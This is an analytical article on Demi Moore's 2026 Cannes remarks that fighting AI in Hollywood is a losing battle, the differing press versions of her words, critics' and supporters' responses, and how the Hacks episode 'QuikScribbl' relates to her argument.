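# Demi Moore's May 2026 Cannes remarks urging Hollywood to work with AI

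## What did Demi Moore say about AI at Cannes?

On 12 May 2026, the American actor Demi Moore told a press conference at the Cannes Film Festival that artificial intelligence "is here" and that fighting it is a losing battle. She said Hollywood would do better to find ways to work with it. In the same answer, she said that the industry was "probably not" doing enough to protect itself, and that AI could never replace the soul from which true art comes. Some people in film agreed with her and others objected. The film site SlashFilm cited an episode of the television comedy *Hacks* as a rebuttal to her remarks.

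### The festival and its jury

Cannes, on the French Riviera, hosts the most prestigious film festival in the world. In 2026, a jury of nine chose the winner of the top prize, the Palme d'Or, from the 22 films in the main section, the Competition. Park Chan-wook, the director of *Oldboy*, was the first Korean filmmaker to preside over the jury, as Halliwell noted for Reuters. The other jurors were the actors Moore, Ruth Negga, Isaach de Bankolé and Stellan Skarsgård, the directors Chloé Zhao, Laura Wandel and Diego Céspedes, and the screenwriter Paul Laverty. Moore had last come to Cannes in 2024 with *The Substance*, a horror film in which she plays an ageing actress desperate to be young again. She received her first Oscar nomination for the role.

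The jurors met the press on opening day, before the Competition films had begun to screen, so reporters asked mostly about other subjects, including politics and AI. Thierry Frémaux, who runs the festival, had said the day before that jurors should have opinions only on the films, according to Screen Daily.

In this debate "AI" nearly always means generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, video or voices. The software picks up patterns in that work, and a user can then type a request and get back a page of dialogue, a few seconds of film or a voice reading a line. Film workers had reason to fear it because it could do part of their work more cheaply and had been trained on work they had made. AFP's *Battle for cinema's soul begins at Cannes* (2026) reports that thousands of French performers and filmmakers signed an open letter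 earlier that year accusing AI platforms of "plundering" artistic labour. Job losses were already mounting among dubbing artists and translators, according to Prothom Alo's *Cannes Film Festival opens, grappling with AI and Hollywood*.

Actors worried that productions might no longer need them on camera. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice, and one of the late Val Kilmer had been made for a new film with his family's consent. A synthetic performer looks like an actor but copies no single real person. The best-known example, Tilly Norwood, caused an uproar in 2025. But Davies pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Demi Moore says Hollywood has to 'find ways' to work with AI* that, by the time Moore spoke, Norwood had appeared only in a music video by its own makers.

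Two American unions come up often in the argument. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA) represents performers. Both went on strike in 2023, with protection from AI among their main demands. SAG-AFTRA had reached a tentative new contract with the studios shortly before Moore spoke.

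On the Monday, Frémaux had already said that the festival stood with everyone whose job AI might harm, and he had called for legislation. Newsday (2026) quoted him as saying, "We need to control this." He also imagined a label for films made without AI, like the ones on organic food. The same day, the festival announced a multi-year sponsorship deal with Meta, which invests heavily in AI. Reports conflict on the festival's own rules. Halliwell wrote that Cannes did not allow generative AI in Competition, while Newsday reported that the festival had issued no decree against AI in its selections. Any ban clearly didn't cover the whole programme, since it included Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, for which Soderbergh had used Meta's software to create some of the imagery.

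Few of the people Moore was advising were in town. The big Hollywood studios had brought no new blockbuster to Cannes, and reporters asked Frémaux why. He said the industry was going through "a major shake-up", according to Shafer and Donnelly's report in the trade paper Variety, *Demi Moore Says Hollywood Must ‘Find Ways’ to Work With AI*. He attributed this to the pandemic, the writers' strike (which he linked to AI), mergers, restructuring and the triumph of streaming. In remarks carried by NDTV, he added that each studio had its own strategy and that he hoped the studios' films would come back.

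Journalists offered more mundane reasons. Sentinel Colorado mentioned the cost of flying in stars and the fear of a rocky reception. TheWrap's *Cannes Day 1* (2026) pointed to the last *Indiana Jones* film, which got lukewarm reviews at Cannes and earned less than it cost. AI enters Frémaux's account only through the strike, so the empty seats are weak evidence of how the technology was affecting Hollywood.

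### The question and her answer

A Variety reporter asked Moore how AI was affecting the movie business and whether there should be more regulation. Moore called it a big question. Shafer and Donnelly paraphrase the reporter's question rather than quote it. No Film School's *Demi Moore and Paul Laverty Clash Over AI at Cannes* also paraphrases it, but gives the second half as whether enough is being done to regulate AI.

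Moore first spoke about resistance in general, saying, "I always feel that against-ness breeds against-ness." She then said that AI "is here", so fighting it means fighting "a battle that we will lose", and that finding ways to work with it is "a more valuable path". In her answer, she did not say what those ways might be or mention any tool, contract term or law.

She then turned to the second half of the question, which she phrased as "are we doing enough to protect ourselves?" She said she didn't know, but that her inclination "would be to say probably not". Protection is a broader term than Variety's "regulation", which usually means government rules, because it could also come from a union contract or a lawsuit. It is unclear who she meant by "we". Halliwell took it to mean the film industry, which fits the question best.

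She finished by saying that there were "beautiful aspects" to being able to use AI and that there "really isn't anything to fear", because AI can never replace the source of true art, which she said "comes from the soul" and not from anything physical. She said that this soul, or spirit, is in the people sitting in the room and in everyone who creates, and that nothing technical could recreate it.

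In Variety's version the whole answer runs to fewer than two hundred words. It contains at least six claims, and any of them could be true while others are false:

1. Opposing something provokes more opposition.
2. AI has arrived in film, and a fight against it will fail.
3. Working with AI is worth more than fighting it.
4. The industry is probably not doing enough to protect itself.
5. AI has good uses in film.
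6. AI cannot replace the soul that true art comes from, so there is nothing to fear.

The second is a form of the inevitability claim, which holds that resisting AI is pointless because it will spread through film whatever anyone does. It is easily confused with the first objection, that fighting AI makes matters worse. Evidence that a strike or lawsuit had won something would greatly weaken the second objection but leave the first largely unaffected, since a group can win its demands and still make the other side less willing to compromise.

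Moore did not say what she meant by fighting AI. If she meant trying to keep it out of film altogether, her second claim is fairly modest and consistent with her fourth, since the industry could accept the technology and still bargain hard over the terms. If fighting also includes bargaining, lawsuits and new laws, the two claims are in tension, because those are the main ways an industry could protect itself.

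The fourth claim, about the need for protection, is also in tension with the sixth, that there is nothing to fear. Moore was most likely talking about livelihoods in the fourth and art in the sixth. A dubbing artist can lose work to a synthetic voice that has no soul if the distributor accepts it. On that reading, the sixth claim could be right and still offer little comfort to the people who were worried.

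### Where "against-ness" comes from

The word "againstness," which Moore used at the start of her answer, appeared earlier in spiritual writing. In *Making the First Move*, Morton quotes the American teacher John-Roger, who defined peace as "the cessation of againstness." John-Roger, born Roger Hinkins, was a former English teacher whose Santa Monica foundation oversaw self-improvement courses called Insight Seminars. At least 50,000 people had taken the Insight training by the time the Los Angeles Times profiled him in 1988. Morton adds that after people stop being against something, someone still has to propose a workable alternative that suits all the parties, which Moore did not do.

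None of this shows that Moore got the word "againstness" from John-Roger or his followers. It is easy to coin, and she had used it before in a different context. She told the actor Amy Adams that she took the lead in *G.I. Jane*, about a woman in elite military training, partly to explore the "elements of againstness" in the story, according to The Escapist's *'Why Wouldn't They Want a Woman?'* (2024). There the word referred to the resistance such a woman would meet. Moore had also applied the idea, without the word, to the pressure on actors to look a certain way. "We don't have to fight against that," she told Michelle Yeoh in Interview magazine, saying it was enough to believe that something else was possible.

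The opening of Moore's answer at Cannes seems to reflect a general attitude to conflict that she held before anyone asked her about AI. The attitude may still be right, but she did not draw it from events in the film business, and it needs evidence from there before it can support any advice to Hollywood.

### The versions in print

Reports differ on her exact words. In the sentence about the battle, Halliwell, Sentinel Colorado, TheWrap's *Demi Moore Thinks Hollywood Must Find Ways to Work With AI* (2026) and ABC News's *Demi Moore says fight against AI is 'a battle'* (Leib, Cohall and Sanders, 2026) include the hedge "in a sense". Shafer and Donnelly, Davies and No Film School leave it out. She almost certainly said it. Three of the four versions that include it also repeat "to" ("to fight it is to, in a sense, to fight"), and editors are much more likely to remove a slip like that than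 to invent one. The phrase may have been just a pause for thought, but leaving it out makes her sound a little surer than she was.

The festival's own page of remarks from all nine jurors has an even softer version of Moore's: "Fighting it totally is probably a lost cause" (Festival de Cannes, 2026). This is a much weaker claim than the one in the press. It allows for partial resistance and treats even total resistance as only probably futile. If those were her words, much of the criticism of her would be aimed at a claim she didn't make.

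The words "totally" and "probably" on the festival's page are probably not Moore's own and seem to be a festival editor's summary. The page also shortens the other jurors' remarks and puts them in quotation marks. TheWrap's round-up of the first day quotes Laverty as saying that the festival "has a wonderful poster" before he discussed the actors he said Hollywood had blacklisted over Gaza. The festival's page quotes him as finding it "wonderful that the Festival chose a poster with Susan Sarandon", which is close in meaning but worded differently. The reporters' version is therefore a better record of what Moore said. The festival's summary also leaves out her doubt about protection.

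TheWrap mistakenly merged Moore's answer about AI with an earlier one about politics. Someone at the press conference had asked her whether speaking freely about politics could hurt the movie business, which was topical after a row over politics and film at the Berlin festival in February. Park had answered that art and politics are not in conflict. Moore said she hoped speaking out would do no harm, and that if artists "start censoring ourselves" they shut down the core of their creativity. TheWrap placed this directly after "probably not", as though it were part of her answer about AI, and did the same in its round-up. Readers of that version alone could conclude that Moore regarded limits on AI as a kind of self-censorship. Shafer and Donnelly's report keeps the two answers separate and does not suggest that she connected them.

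The headlines shortened her answer further and usually dropped her doubt about protection. Variety kept it as "'Probably Not' Doing Enough Regulation", replacing her word with the reporter's, "regulation". TheWrap also kept it, with "Even If We Probably Haven't Protected Ourselves From It". The Los Angeles Times headline had her telling Hollywood to work with AI and "not fight it", and ABC's mentioned only the losing battle. Halliwell's report opened with Moore urging the industry both to work with AI and to protect itself from it, but the same story also ran as Reuters' *Ahead of Cannes opening, Demi Moore calls fighting AI a losing battle* (2026), which left both points out of the headline. Later in the festival, Newsday reduced her remarks to a single clause about the battle.

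Two more headlines were about the quarrel and included none of her claims. No Film School reported a "clash" with Laverty, who spoke after her and wanted to discuss who owns the AI companies. The A.V. Club's headline was *Demi Moore parrots some AI talking points at Cannes*.

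## Who objected, who agreed, and on what grounds?

Paul Laverty, the juror in the supposed clash, is a Scottish screenwriter who has long worked with the director Ken Loach. Two of their films won the Palme d'Or. He asked who owned AI and did not address whether anyone could stop it. Most of Moore's other critics disputed her claim that the fight was a losing one. Several famous actors made some form of that claim before or after she did.

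### Laverty on who owns AI

According to No Film School, Laverty asked, "Who owns these great corporations?" He named Peter Thiel, the American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and said Thiel cared nothing about equality or who had access to the technology. Ownership mattered to him because the owners choose the algorithms that "affect our lives in the deepest way" and then assume everyone else will go along. He also pointed to the strain data centres put on water supplies and the people nearby. He said people should not let "tech-bro billionaires" dictate how they live and should demand a "more transparent and democratic" way of making AI.

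Laverty, like Moore, assumed that someone would go on making AI, but he cared about the terms. Even if Moore is right and no union or government can keep generative AI out of film, someone still has to decide whether AI companies must disclose which films they trained on, whether they must pay for them, and whether anyone outside those companies gets a say. Her claim about the losing battle does not settle these questions, so it does not answer him. But he was no more specific than she was. He did not explain what a transparent AI company would have to disclose, or how film workers could gain a democratic say over companies they neither own nor run.

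Laverty and Moore disagreed, but "clash", No Film School's word, is too strong. Laverty objected to companies that expect the world to follow them whatever the consequences, just after Moore had advised Hollywood to stop resisting. He also listed things to worry about, though she had said there was nothing to fear. But his printed remarks do not mention Moore or directly contradict any sentence of hers, and No Film School's own article goes on to describe "two different takes". Wilkinson (2026), in *Paul Laverty, Demi Moore and Park Chan-Wook speak out at Cannes*, covered the same press conference and reported no dispute between them, but this is weak evidence because Wilkinson did not cover AI at all. Shafer and Donnelly and the Festival de Cannes summary both covered Moore's answer on AI and left out Laverty's, which would be odd if two jurors had quarrelled in front of the press.

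Film Stories' *Cannes 2026 and the unanswered question about AI in cinema* (2026) credits Laverty with asking who gets the money and the power if the industry simply accepts AI, a question it says most film-makers had not asked. Its example is Paramount, which David Ellison's company Skydance acquired in 2025. Ellison has said he wants the studio to "embrace AI", partly to reduce costs, and his father, Larry Ellison, heads the technology firm Oracle. A writer at Paramount who took Moore's advice would work with AI largely on the Ellisons' terms.

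Film Stories also thought Moore was right that AI had arrived. At the film market held alongside the festival, sellers were offering several films made partly or wholly with AI. The makers of one, an action fantasy called *Hell Grind*, who were trying to sell it, said it had cost $500,000 and would have cost $50 million without AI. Film Stories doubted that audiences would pay to see such films.

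### The charge of repeating talking points

The A.V. Club accused Moore in its headline of parroting "AI talking points". It countered that the AI takeover of Hollywood "has not happened yet", although plenty of people want everyone to think it is coming any day. As evidence, it cited Disney's partnership with OpenAI, which ran into trouble when OpenAI discontinued its video generator, Sora.

Moore said AI was "here", however, not that it had taken over Hollywood, and some productions can use AI without it taking over the whole business. The end of Sora is more relevant to her forecast. A leading AI company dropped its best-known video product, so the technology is not advancing on every front. That counts against the claim that its victory is certain, though Sora is only one product.

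The headline's charge concerns where her words came from. They did resemble what people in the AI business were telling film-makers. Film Stories, which also found a "familiar talking point" in her answer, described the first World AI Film Festival, held on the Riviera a few weeks earlier. Its founder had warned that AI was a tidal wave and that people must embrace it or be destroyed. But similar wording does not show that anyone had coached her. The gossip blog Celebitchy joked that she must have attended the same "selling-AI-to-Hollywood meeting" as the actors Sandra Bullock and Reese Witherspoon, but offered no evidence of one. Her opening line about "against-ness", a word she had long used, did not come from the technology companies. Even if Moore did repeat a talking point, it could still be true, so the repetition is a reason to check the claim but does not refute it.

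### SlashFilm's reply

SlashFilm's *Hollywood Needs To Learn A Lesson About AI* goes through Moore's answer almost line by line, starting by dismissing her sentence about "against-ness" because it "really says nothing at all". That is a little harsh, since the sentence makes a claim about conflict that could be true or false. Celebitchy takes the sentence more seriously and objects that, by Moore's logic, nobody could ever be against anything.

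SlashFilm next rejected her claim that AI was a battle Hollywood would lose. Its main support was a speech in *Hacks* by a fictional comedy writer, who tells an investor that the people who call AI inevitable are the ones making it happen. SlashFilm then concluded that AI "isn't actually 'inevitable,' nor should we let it become inevitable". That appeal makes sense only if protest can still change what happens. SlashFilm gave no example of a protest that had kept AI out of a production or changed a studio's plans, though such examples may exist.

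SlashFilm was most sympathetic to Moore's remarks about the soul. It quoted them at length, called them "a nice thought" and said it wanted to agree. But it objected that studio heads who put profit before artistic merit will replace writers, and even actors, whenever it suits them, and that it is "genuinely foolish" to expect otherwise. SlashFilm paraphrased Moore as claiming that AI could never fully replace artists, when she had spoken only of the source of true art. The objection is still a good one, because it seriously weakens her conclusion that there "really isn't anything to fear".

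SlashFilm cited "Netflix movies", which explain every turn of the plot for viewers who are probably looking at their phones, as a sign of what was coming. It feared that studios would shelve better projects for "easily digestible slop" made with AI. But SlashFilm did not say that AI had written any of these films. If people wrote them, they show that companies will settle for weaker work when it suits them, which supports the point about executives but is little evidence about the software.

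SlashFilm ends its article by calling for protest against AI in creative work to continue "no matter what", arguing that worse art is the "only outcome" of accepting the technology. But it considered no films that had used AI, so it had no grounds for ruling out a good one.

SlashFilm quoted most of Moore's answer but left out the point on which the two were closest, her statement that the industry was "probably not" doing enough to protect itself. A reader who knew her remarks only from SlashFilm's article would think she was content with how things were going.

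### What people posted

Fox News' *Demi Moore sparks ‘fascist propaganda’ backlash at Cannes* and MEAWW's *Demi Moore sparks backlash after urging Hollywood to ‘work with AI’* (2026) each quoted a handful of social media posts. An editor who wants a story about a backlash will pick angry posts, so these don't show how many people were angry or what film workers thought. They still indicate which arguments people were making, and some of those were better than the headlines suggest.

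Several people objected that AI's presence doesn't show how to treat it. One poster quoted by MEAWW called "it's here" an "utterly meaningless" argument, since nobody has to help a destructive technology along just because it exists. The critic John Bleasdale made the same point in The New World: "cancer is here; fascism is here." These objections answer "AI is here" as an argument on its own, but Moore also said that fighting AI would fail, and AI's existence doesn't settle whether it would. Bleasdale's comparison with cancer suggests that resistance could be worthwhile even if it can't fully succeed, because doctors treat many cancers they don't expect to cure, and patients live longer as a result.

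One critic complained, in a post in the Fox News article, that defenders of AI never argue that it is "good in itself", only that it is inevitable. Moore did mention "beautiful aspects" but named none, and a Celebitchy reader asked what they were.

Other people objected to Moore herself. One said she sounded like "an investor not an artist", a 1990s star who had grown rich and stopped caring whether the business could last. Another said that people "nowhere near organizing" are always the first to tell everyone else to stop fighting. Some readers of Celebitchy suspected that established stars hoped to earn money from digital replicas of their younger selves. Moore's wealth has no bearing on whether her prediction is correct, though it does affect who would be harmed if she is wrong. Film Stories similarly observed that the veteran directors James Cameron and George Miller, who had also spoken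 up for AI, were less exposed to the job losses it might cause.

The sharpest critics accused Moore of inconsistency. One, quoted by MEAWW, sarcastically called her statements "a battle we will lose" and "there really isn't anything to fear" a "totally reasonable pair". A Celebitchy reader found her answer confusing because containing AI and setting boundaries for it "is a form of resistance". Another poster called her stance "absolutely useless" but made nearly the same argument as Moore, insisting that guardrails were necessary and that Hollywood had missed its chance to put protections in place.

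Her supporters mostly repeated the claim that AI was inevitable. One told Fox News' readers that AI was the future of film and that those who did not adopt it would fall behind. Another wrote that the genie was not going back in the lamp. A third had a better argument, challenging her critics to describe a "logical pathway" against AI and saying that their posts would not change the minds of the millions already using it. SlashFilm's only answer to that challenge was continued protest. Still, public use alone doesn't decide whether studios use AI, which also depends on contracts and laws.

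Readers of Celebitchy split along similar lines. Some found Moore pragmatic. Others listed technologies that had attracted attention and then faded or stayed niche, such as the MiniDisc and 3D printing. One reader thought there was no going back but wanted strict limits and heavy taxes on AI companies. Few professional commentators considered this position, which accepts Moore's premise but not her advice.

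### Goldberg and del Toro

Whoopi Goldberg, who starred with Moore in *Ghost* (1990), responded on the American talk show *The View*. The programme had played Moore's line about the losing battle in a montage with clips of Witherspoon, the former Meta executive Sheryl Sandberg and the self-help author Mel Robbins. The theme was that women should not let men, who use AI more, leave them behind. The Daily Beast's *Whoopi Goldberg Has Harsh Message for Her ‘Ghost’ Co-Star on ‘The View’* (2026) presents Goldberg's response as a break between the two, although Moore had been talking about the film industry and had not mentioned women's use of AI.

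Goldberg said, "I don't like being pushed the way I feel I'm being pushed," and told viewers to go at their own pace. She also wanted to see more people of colour giving this kind of advice, because she did not feel represented by the women in the montage. *Hollywood star Whoopi Goldberg reveals where she stands on AI*, from Film News, quotes her more fully. There she says that she will get to AI "in my own time" and compares it to the internet, which has been both great and not great. She therefore shared Moore's expectation that AI was coming, for herself at least, and "harsh" is a poor description of what she said.

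The journalist Kara Swisher, a guest host that day, came closer to Laverty's position. She stood by her earlier defence of Witherspoon's advice that women should learn the basics of AI. But she said that someone who gives that advice without mentioning safety ends up looking "like a creature of these incredibly wealthy people", as TheWrap's *‘The View’: Kara Swisher Mocks Sunny Hostin for Using ChatGPT* reports. She complained that the women in the montage had also left out data centres, climate damage and billionaires' access to President Trump. Her criticism was slightly unfair to Moore, who had raised the question of protection at Cannes, though not in the line that the programme played.

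Moore's most prominent opponent at Cannes was the Mexican director Guillermo del Toro, who was presenting a restored print of *Pan's Labyrinth*, his 2006 fantasy set in Franco's Spain. According to TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026), he told the audience that the film was more pertinent than ever "because they tell us everything is useless to resist" and tell us that an app can make art. Outlook India places his speech on the festival's opening day, the same day as Moore's press conference.

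Del Toro's speech at Cannes was probably not a reply to Moore, though it can be read as one. He did not name her, and he had held these views for some time. In 2025 he had said that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. In January 2026 he told an interviewer that when people say art is not important, it is "always the prelude to fascism". PinkNews' *Guillermo del Toro says AI art is a ‘prelude to fascism’* (2026) applies the phrase to AI art itself, which goes further than the words it quotes.

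Moore and del Toro agreed on more than the coverage suggests. Both thought that technology could not do what an artist does, and both told people not to be afraid. Moore took this as a reason to work with AI, while del Toro took it as a reason to resist. Del Toro spoke of hope and of leaving "a mark", as the girl in his film does, but he did not predict that the resisters would win. Someone with that view could accept Moore's forecast and still reject her advice.

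### The actors who sounded like Moore

Witherspoon had set off a similar argument a month earlier. In a video posted on 15 April 2026, she described asking ten women at her book club whether they used AI. Three did, only one of them confidently. Bloomberg's *Women Worry That Admitting They Use AI Will Hurt Them at Work* (2026) quotes her as saying, "That means 70% of that group is not keeping up." This assumes that women who don't use AI are falling behind, which is what she was trying to show. Many commenters disputed that assumption, rejecting the premise that everyone must accept AI and citing its environmental and mental harms, according to Miami Herald's *Reese Witherspoon Urges Women to Join the ‘AI Revolution’*.

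Within a week, Witherspoon replied that she did not believe computers should replace humanity, as The Express Tribune's *Reese Witherspoon on backlash over AI comments* (2026) reports. She also called people's concerns "valid" and mentioned jobs and the environment, according to Fortune (2026). Fast Company Middle East's *Sorry, Reese Witherspoon is correct about AI* defended her. SlashFilm treated her and Moore as making one argument, but Moore was discussing whether an industry should fight AI, while Witherspoon was advising individuals to learn a skill, which they can do while supporting a strike against the same technology.

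Bullock's remarks are closer to Moore's because she was talking about entertainment. At a business conference in April, an interviewer asked her about trailers for her film *Practical Magic 2* that fans had made with AI. She said it was time to "lean into" the technology and make a friend of it "in some dark way", according to TheWrap's *Sandra Bullock Hasn’t Seen Those AI Trailers for ‘Practical Magic 2’*. Pam Abdy, an executive at Warner Bros., which is releasing the film, was on stage with her and called the trailers "not great" but "exciting". In *Ignoring her time in The Net*, The A.V. Club mocked Bullock for wanting peace with "our AI overlords", a phrase it used again when it mocked Moore.

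The Israeli actor Gal Gadot put the claim more starkly at the end of the summer. Gadot has a part in *Bitcoin*, a thriller by the director Doug Liman that uses generative AI for its lighting and backdrops. "The train has left the station," she said on a podcast, adding that actors would work with AI or be "out of the game completely". She also said she was afraid of AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin*, treats this as one more blunder by an actor known for them. He also reports that Gadot's lawyers spent six months going through every scenario they could think of to make sure that AI had nothing to do with her performance.

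Gadot worked with AI but also fought it, apparently successfully, over the part of the film that mattered most to her. Her example fits the modest reading of Moore's advice and counts against the view that all resistance fails. It also shows how much the advice depends on who receives it, since a star can pay lawyers for six months, while an extra or a dubbing artist has to rely on a union or the law.

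Other film-makers accepted AI on different grounds. Peter Jackson, the director of *The Lord of the Rings*, received an honorary Palme d'Or at the festival and called AI "just a tool like any other". He expected some people to make great films with it and others to make bad ones, according to DW. Steven Soderbergh defended the AI imagery in his Lennon documentary by comparing it to the drum machine, saying "we still have drummers". Bleasdale replied that Soderbergh should try finding work as a session drummer in the 1980s. Neither director's argument depends on AI being inevitable, because if AI is useful, directors have a reason to use it even if the industry could have kept it out.

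These names do not show that Hollywood had come to agree with Moore. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, The Hollywood Reporter described the mood at Cannes as "something more like uneasy acceptance", but it used Moore's own remark to illustrate that mood, so it is hardly separate support for her. Reactions to her claim about art were also mixed, and Air Mail answered that machines had already recreated what she said they never could.

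Boots Riley, who directed Moore in *I Love Boosters*, criticized Martin Scorsese for praising generative software from the company Black Forest Labs. Riley wrote that he would merely have sneered in private if Scorsese had only used the software. He objected to a great director lending his prestige to a campaign to "push the industry toward it", according to TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company*. "They need him," he added. Moore promoted no company, so the criticism applies less to her. But if Riley is right that the AI business needs endorsements from artists, then AI's spread through film depends partly on what those artists say, and a star who calls the fight against it hopeless makes that fight slightly harder to win.

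Moore does not appear to have replied to any of this. Fox News asked her for comment but published no answer, and no later public statement by her about AI is known.

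## What does the "Hacks" episode say about AI, and does it answer Moore?

The episode that SlashFilm told Moore to watch is "QuikScribbl", the sixth of the fifth season of *Hacks*. HBO Max released it on 7 May 2026, five days before she spoke at Cannes, so its writers were answering a common argument for AI and not her version of it. (SlashFilm misspells the title as "QuickScribbl" and in one heading puts the episode in season three.)

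Lucia Aniello, Paul W. Downs and Jen Statsky created *Hacks*, which ran for five seasons, from 2021 until 28 May 2026. Its two leads are Deborah Vance, a rich Las Vegas stand-up comedian in her seventies, and Ava Daniels, a writer some forty years younger who goes to work for Deborah after an insensitive tweet makes Ava hard to employ. They repeatedly quarrel and make up, and each changes how the other works. In September 2026, Jean Smart won her fifth Emmy in a row for playing Deborah, according to The A.V. Club's *Jean Smart goes 5 for 5 at the Emmys* (2026). Hannah Einbinder, who plays Ava, had won her Emmy a year earlier.

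The show often had Deborah and Ava argue about public questions. TheWrap's *TV Writers Worry AI Will Replace Them* (2026) describes Deborah giving an older generation's view of a subject such as climate change and Ava answering with a more progressive one. Carolyn Lipka and Joe Mande wrote the AI episode on that pattern, and Statsky made her directorial debut with it.

### The offer and the refusal

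Deborah and her business partner, Marcus, need another $20 million to turn an old casino into a new one, the Diva. The A.V. Club's *The final Hacks double header is for the AI haters* recounts that some of the cost comes from Deborah's demands, which include a giant statue of herself whose legs would frame the entrance. Marcus finds a possible investor in Graham Sweeney, a venture capitalist whose earlier business was medical tubing.

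In return, Sweeney wants to train QuikScribbl on Deborah's entire body of work to give it a comic voice. QuikScribbl is a large language model, an AI system that generates text, which he is developing for people who want to sound funnier and cleverer than they are. Autostraddle gives the example of a bridesmaid struggling with a wedding speech, and Sweeney compares the app to "Photoshopping your brain".

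When Ava objects, Sweeney tells her that AI is "here to stay" and that people can get on board or "get left in the past". Ava calls this "forced inevitability". She says people like him keep insisting that AI is coming whether anyone likes it or not, when they are the ones making it happen and could easily stop. She adds that he says this because he stands to make money if everyone believes him. Sweeney also says he would not censor any of the app's users, even those who wanted to make Hitler seem young and funny.

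Deborah is more flattered than alarmed, because Sweeney has praised her mass appeal and her ratings. The next day Ava tries again, listing the environmental damage, the harm to the economy and a "cataclysmic reshaping of our society". Deborah answers that people whose jobs are replaceable have only themselves to blame, and that Ava will be safe if she is a good enough writer. She adds that she has had her own jokes stolen and is still working. "Everything's unethical if you think about it too much," she says. Ava threatens to sue if Deborah sells any material that Ava helped to write.

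Deborah goes back to Sweeney, agrees to license only the work she did before she met Ava, and shakes his hand. Sweeney then says she will soon use the app to write her own material, as every comedian will. Deborah says she likes doing the work. He asks whether she would turn down help if she were stuck on a punchline. She replies that there is no shortcut, that a joke made with one is no longer art, and that she became a comedian by failing at it. "Why are you trying to optimize the creative process?" she asks, calling it "one of the things we've actually figured out". Sweeney yells that he is trying to make her life easier. Deborah walks away from the deal and settles for a more modest casino, and Sweeney carries on with the app.

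### Sweeney, Ava, Deborah and Moore

| | What should artists do about AI? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeney | Get on board | AI is here to stay, and those who refuse it will be left behind |
| Ava | Refuse it | Its makers are forcing it on everyone for profit, and it will do great harm |
| Deborah, at first | Take the money | Good writers are safe |
| Deborah, in the end | Refuse it | A joke made with a shortcut is not art |
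| Moore | Find ways to work with it | AI is here, fighting it will fail, and it can never replace the soul that art comes from |

One of Moore's reasons, that "AI is here," is almost word for word what Sweeney says. Another, her belief about the soul, is close to what Deborah says when she turns Sweeney down. Deborah and Moore roughly agree that a machine cannot do the part of the work that matters, but Deborah concludes that she should have nothing to do with AI. The episode is therefore a poor rebuttal of Moore's view of art, since its heroine ends up holding a similar one.

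Deborah's earlier confidence also resembles Moore's, but their claims differ. Deborah says that good writers will keep their jobs, which a studio could disprove by firing some. Layoffs would not disprove Moore's claim, because she was talking about art. Both women treat the quality of human work as a reason not to worry, which may be a mistake. Deborah never has to deal with that possibility, because her reasons for refusing don't include other writers' jobs.

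Ava's remark about profit is a good reason to distrust Sweeney, but not Moore. Nobody has reported that Moore had money in AI, and she was not selling anything at Cannes. The same suspicion could also apply to AI's critics. Ava is a writer whose work the app could copy, and Lipka and Mande write television for a living, so all three stand to gain if people reject AI. Ava's suspicion applies better to other programmes from the same season. TheWrap learned that Microsoft paid for its AI tool Copilot to appear in the ABC dramas *High Potential* and *Grey's Anatomy*, which disclosed the arrangement in their credits.

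Ava also argues that AI spreads because particular people decide to spread it. This is true of QuikScribbl, which would not exist if Sweeney had stayed in medical tubing. But she says that *he* could easily stop it, and complains that he gives nobody else a choice. If she is right, the investors could halt the technology and the artists could not, which is close to what Moore told the artists. Ava refutes the idea that AI is a force of nature, but her speech doesn't show that film workers can win, unless calling AI inevitable helps make it inevitable.

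SlashFilm's comparison also makes Moore sound more like Sweeney than she was. Sweeney threatens people who hold back with being left in the past, but Moore made no such threat when she called working with AI "a more valuable path." She also doubted that the industry had enough protection, whereas Sweeney refuses to put any limit on what people do with his app. Ava's complaint that people have no say is, if anything, a reason to share Moore's doubt.

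The plot partly supports Moore. Deborah keeps her jokes out of the app but does not stop it, and presumably Sweeney can look for another comedian. If fighting AI means keeping it out of comedy altogether, she has lost, but she has succeeded in deciding what happens to her own work. Ava gets something by fighting too, although she has not changed anyone's mind about AI at this point. After she threatens to sue, Deborah offers Sweeney a narrower deal that covers only her older, solo material, most likely because of the threat.

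The plot isn't evidence about real apps, because the writers could have given QuikScribbl any ending. They also put Deborah in an unusually strong position. Sweeney asks for her permission and offers to pay, and she doesn't need his $20 million. The French performers and filmmakers who accused AI platforms of plundering their work received no such offer.

Deborah's reasoning also has a gap. She could have taken the money and kept writing her own jokes, since Sweeney could predict that she would use the app but couldn't make her. And if a shortcut spoils a joke, it presumably also spoils the bridesmaid's speech, which Deborah had been happy to help automate. Autostraddle tries to close the gap by arguing that nobody can confine AI to its harmless uses, because companies sell every tool for every purpose. That would explain why Deborah might come to distrust the whole project, but it doesn't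 seem to be what she says, and a narrower licence might have met the objection.

### What the makers said

Downs thought Deborah's reason applied to everyone. He told TheWrap that writing a thank-you letter is worth the trouble even though AI would be faster and cheaper, because the work "is what makes you you". This extends her argument to the bridesmaid, but it turns a point about art into one about character.

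Downs gave Anderson a fuller account on the day of the finale, in *Paul W. Downs on Everything From Why He Does Comedy*. He said he did not use AI but could see why people did, for instance to organise an invitation list or to picture different bushes in the back garden. He thought the harms were greater. AI was cutting out "huge sectors of the workforce", he said, changing people's brains and removing the friction that makes creative work succeed. He was proud that the episode had approached the subject from many angles, and said that although Deborah defended AI, her creative process was too sacred to her to give up.

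Anderson had asked Downs a narrower question, about how to combat the leading artists who had given in to AI's "inevitability" or even become part of it. The question would fit Moore, who had spoken sixteen days earlier, but neither man named her. Downs explained why AI was bad but did not say whether anyone could stop it, and Ava does not say so in her speech either.

Statsky came closer to answering it. At a press conference before the season began, she complained of a "massive push by tech to optimize every part of our lives" and said that "the struggle is part of it". SlashFilm's *Hacks Star Hannah Einbinder Did Not Hold Back About AI* also quotes her as wishing she believed that AI was in better hands. She said "it ain't good" until there were guardrails and "some stoppage mechanism" to protect people's humanity and livelihoods. Because her objection was conditional, she might accept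 AI once those protections exist. Her position was therefore nearer to Moore's doubt about protection than to SlashFilm's demand for protest "no matter what", though she was much less cheerful about AI than Moore and wanted the protection first.

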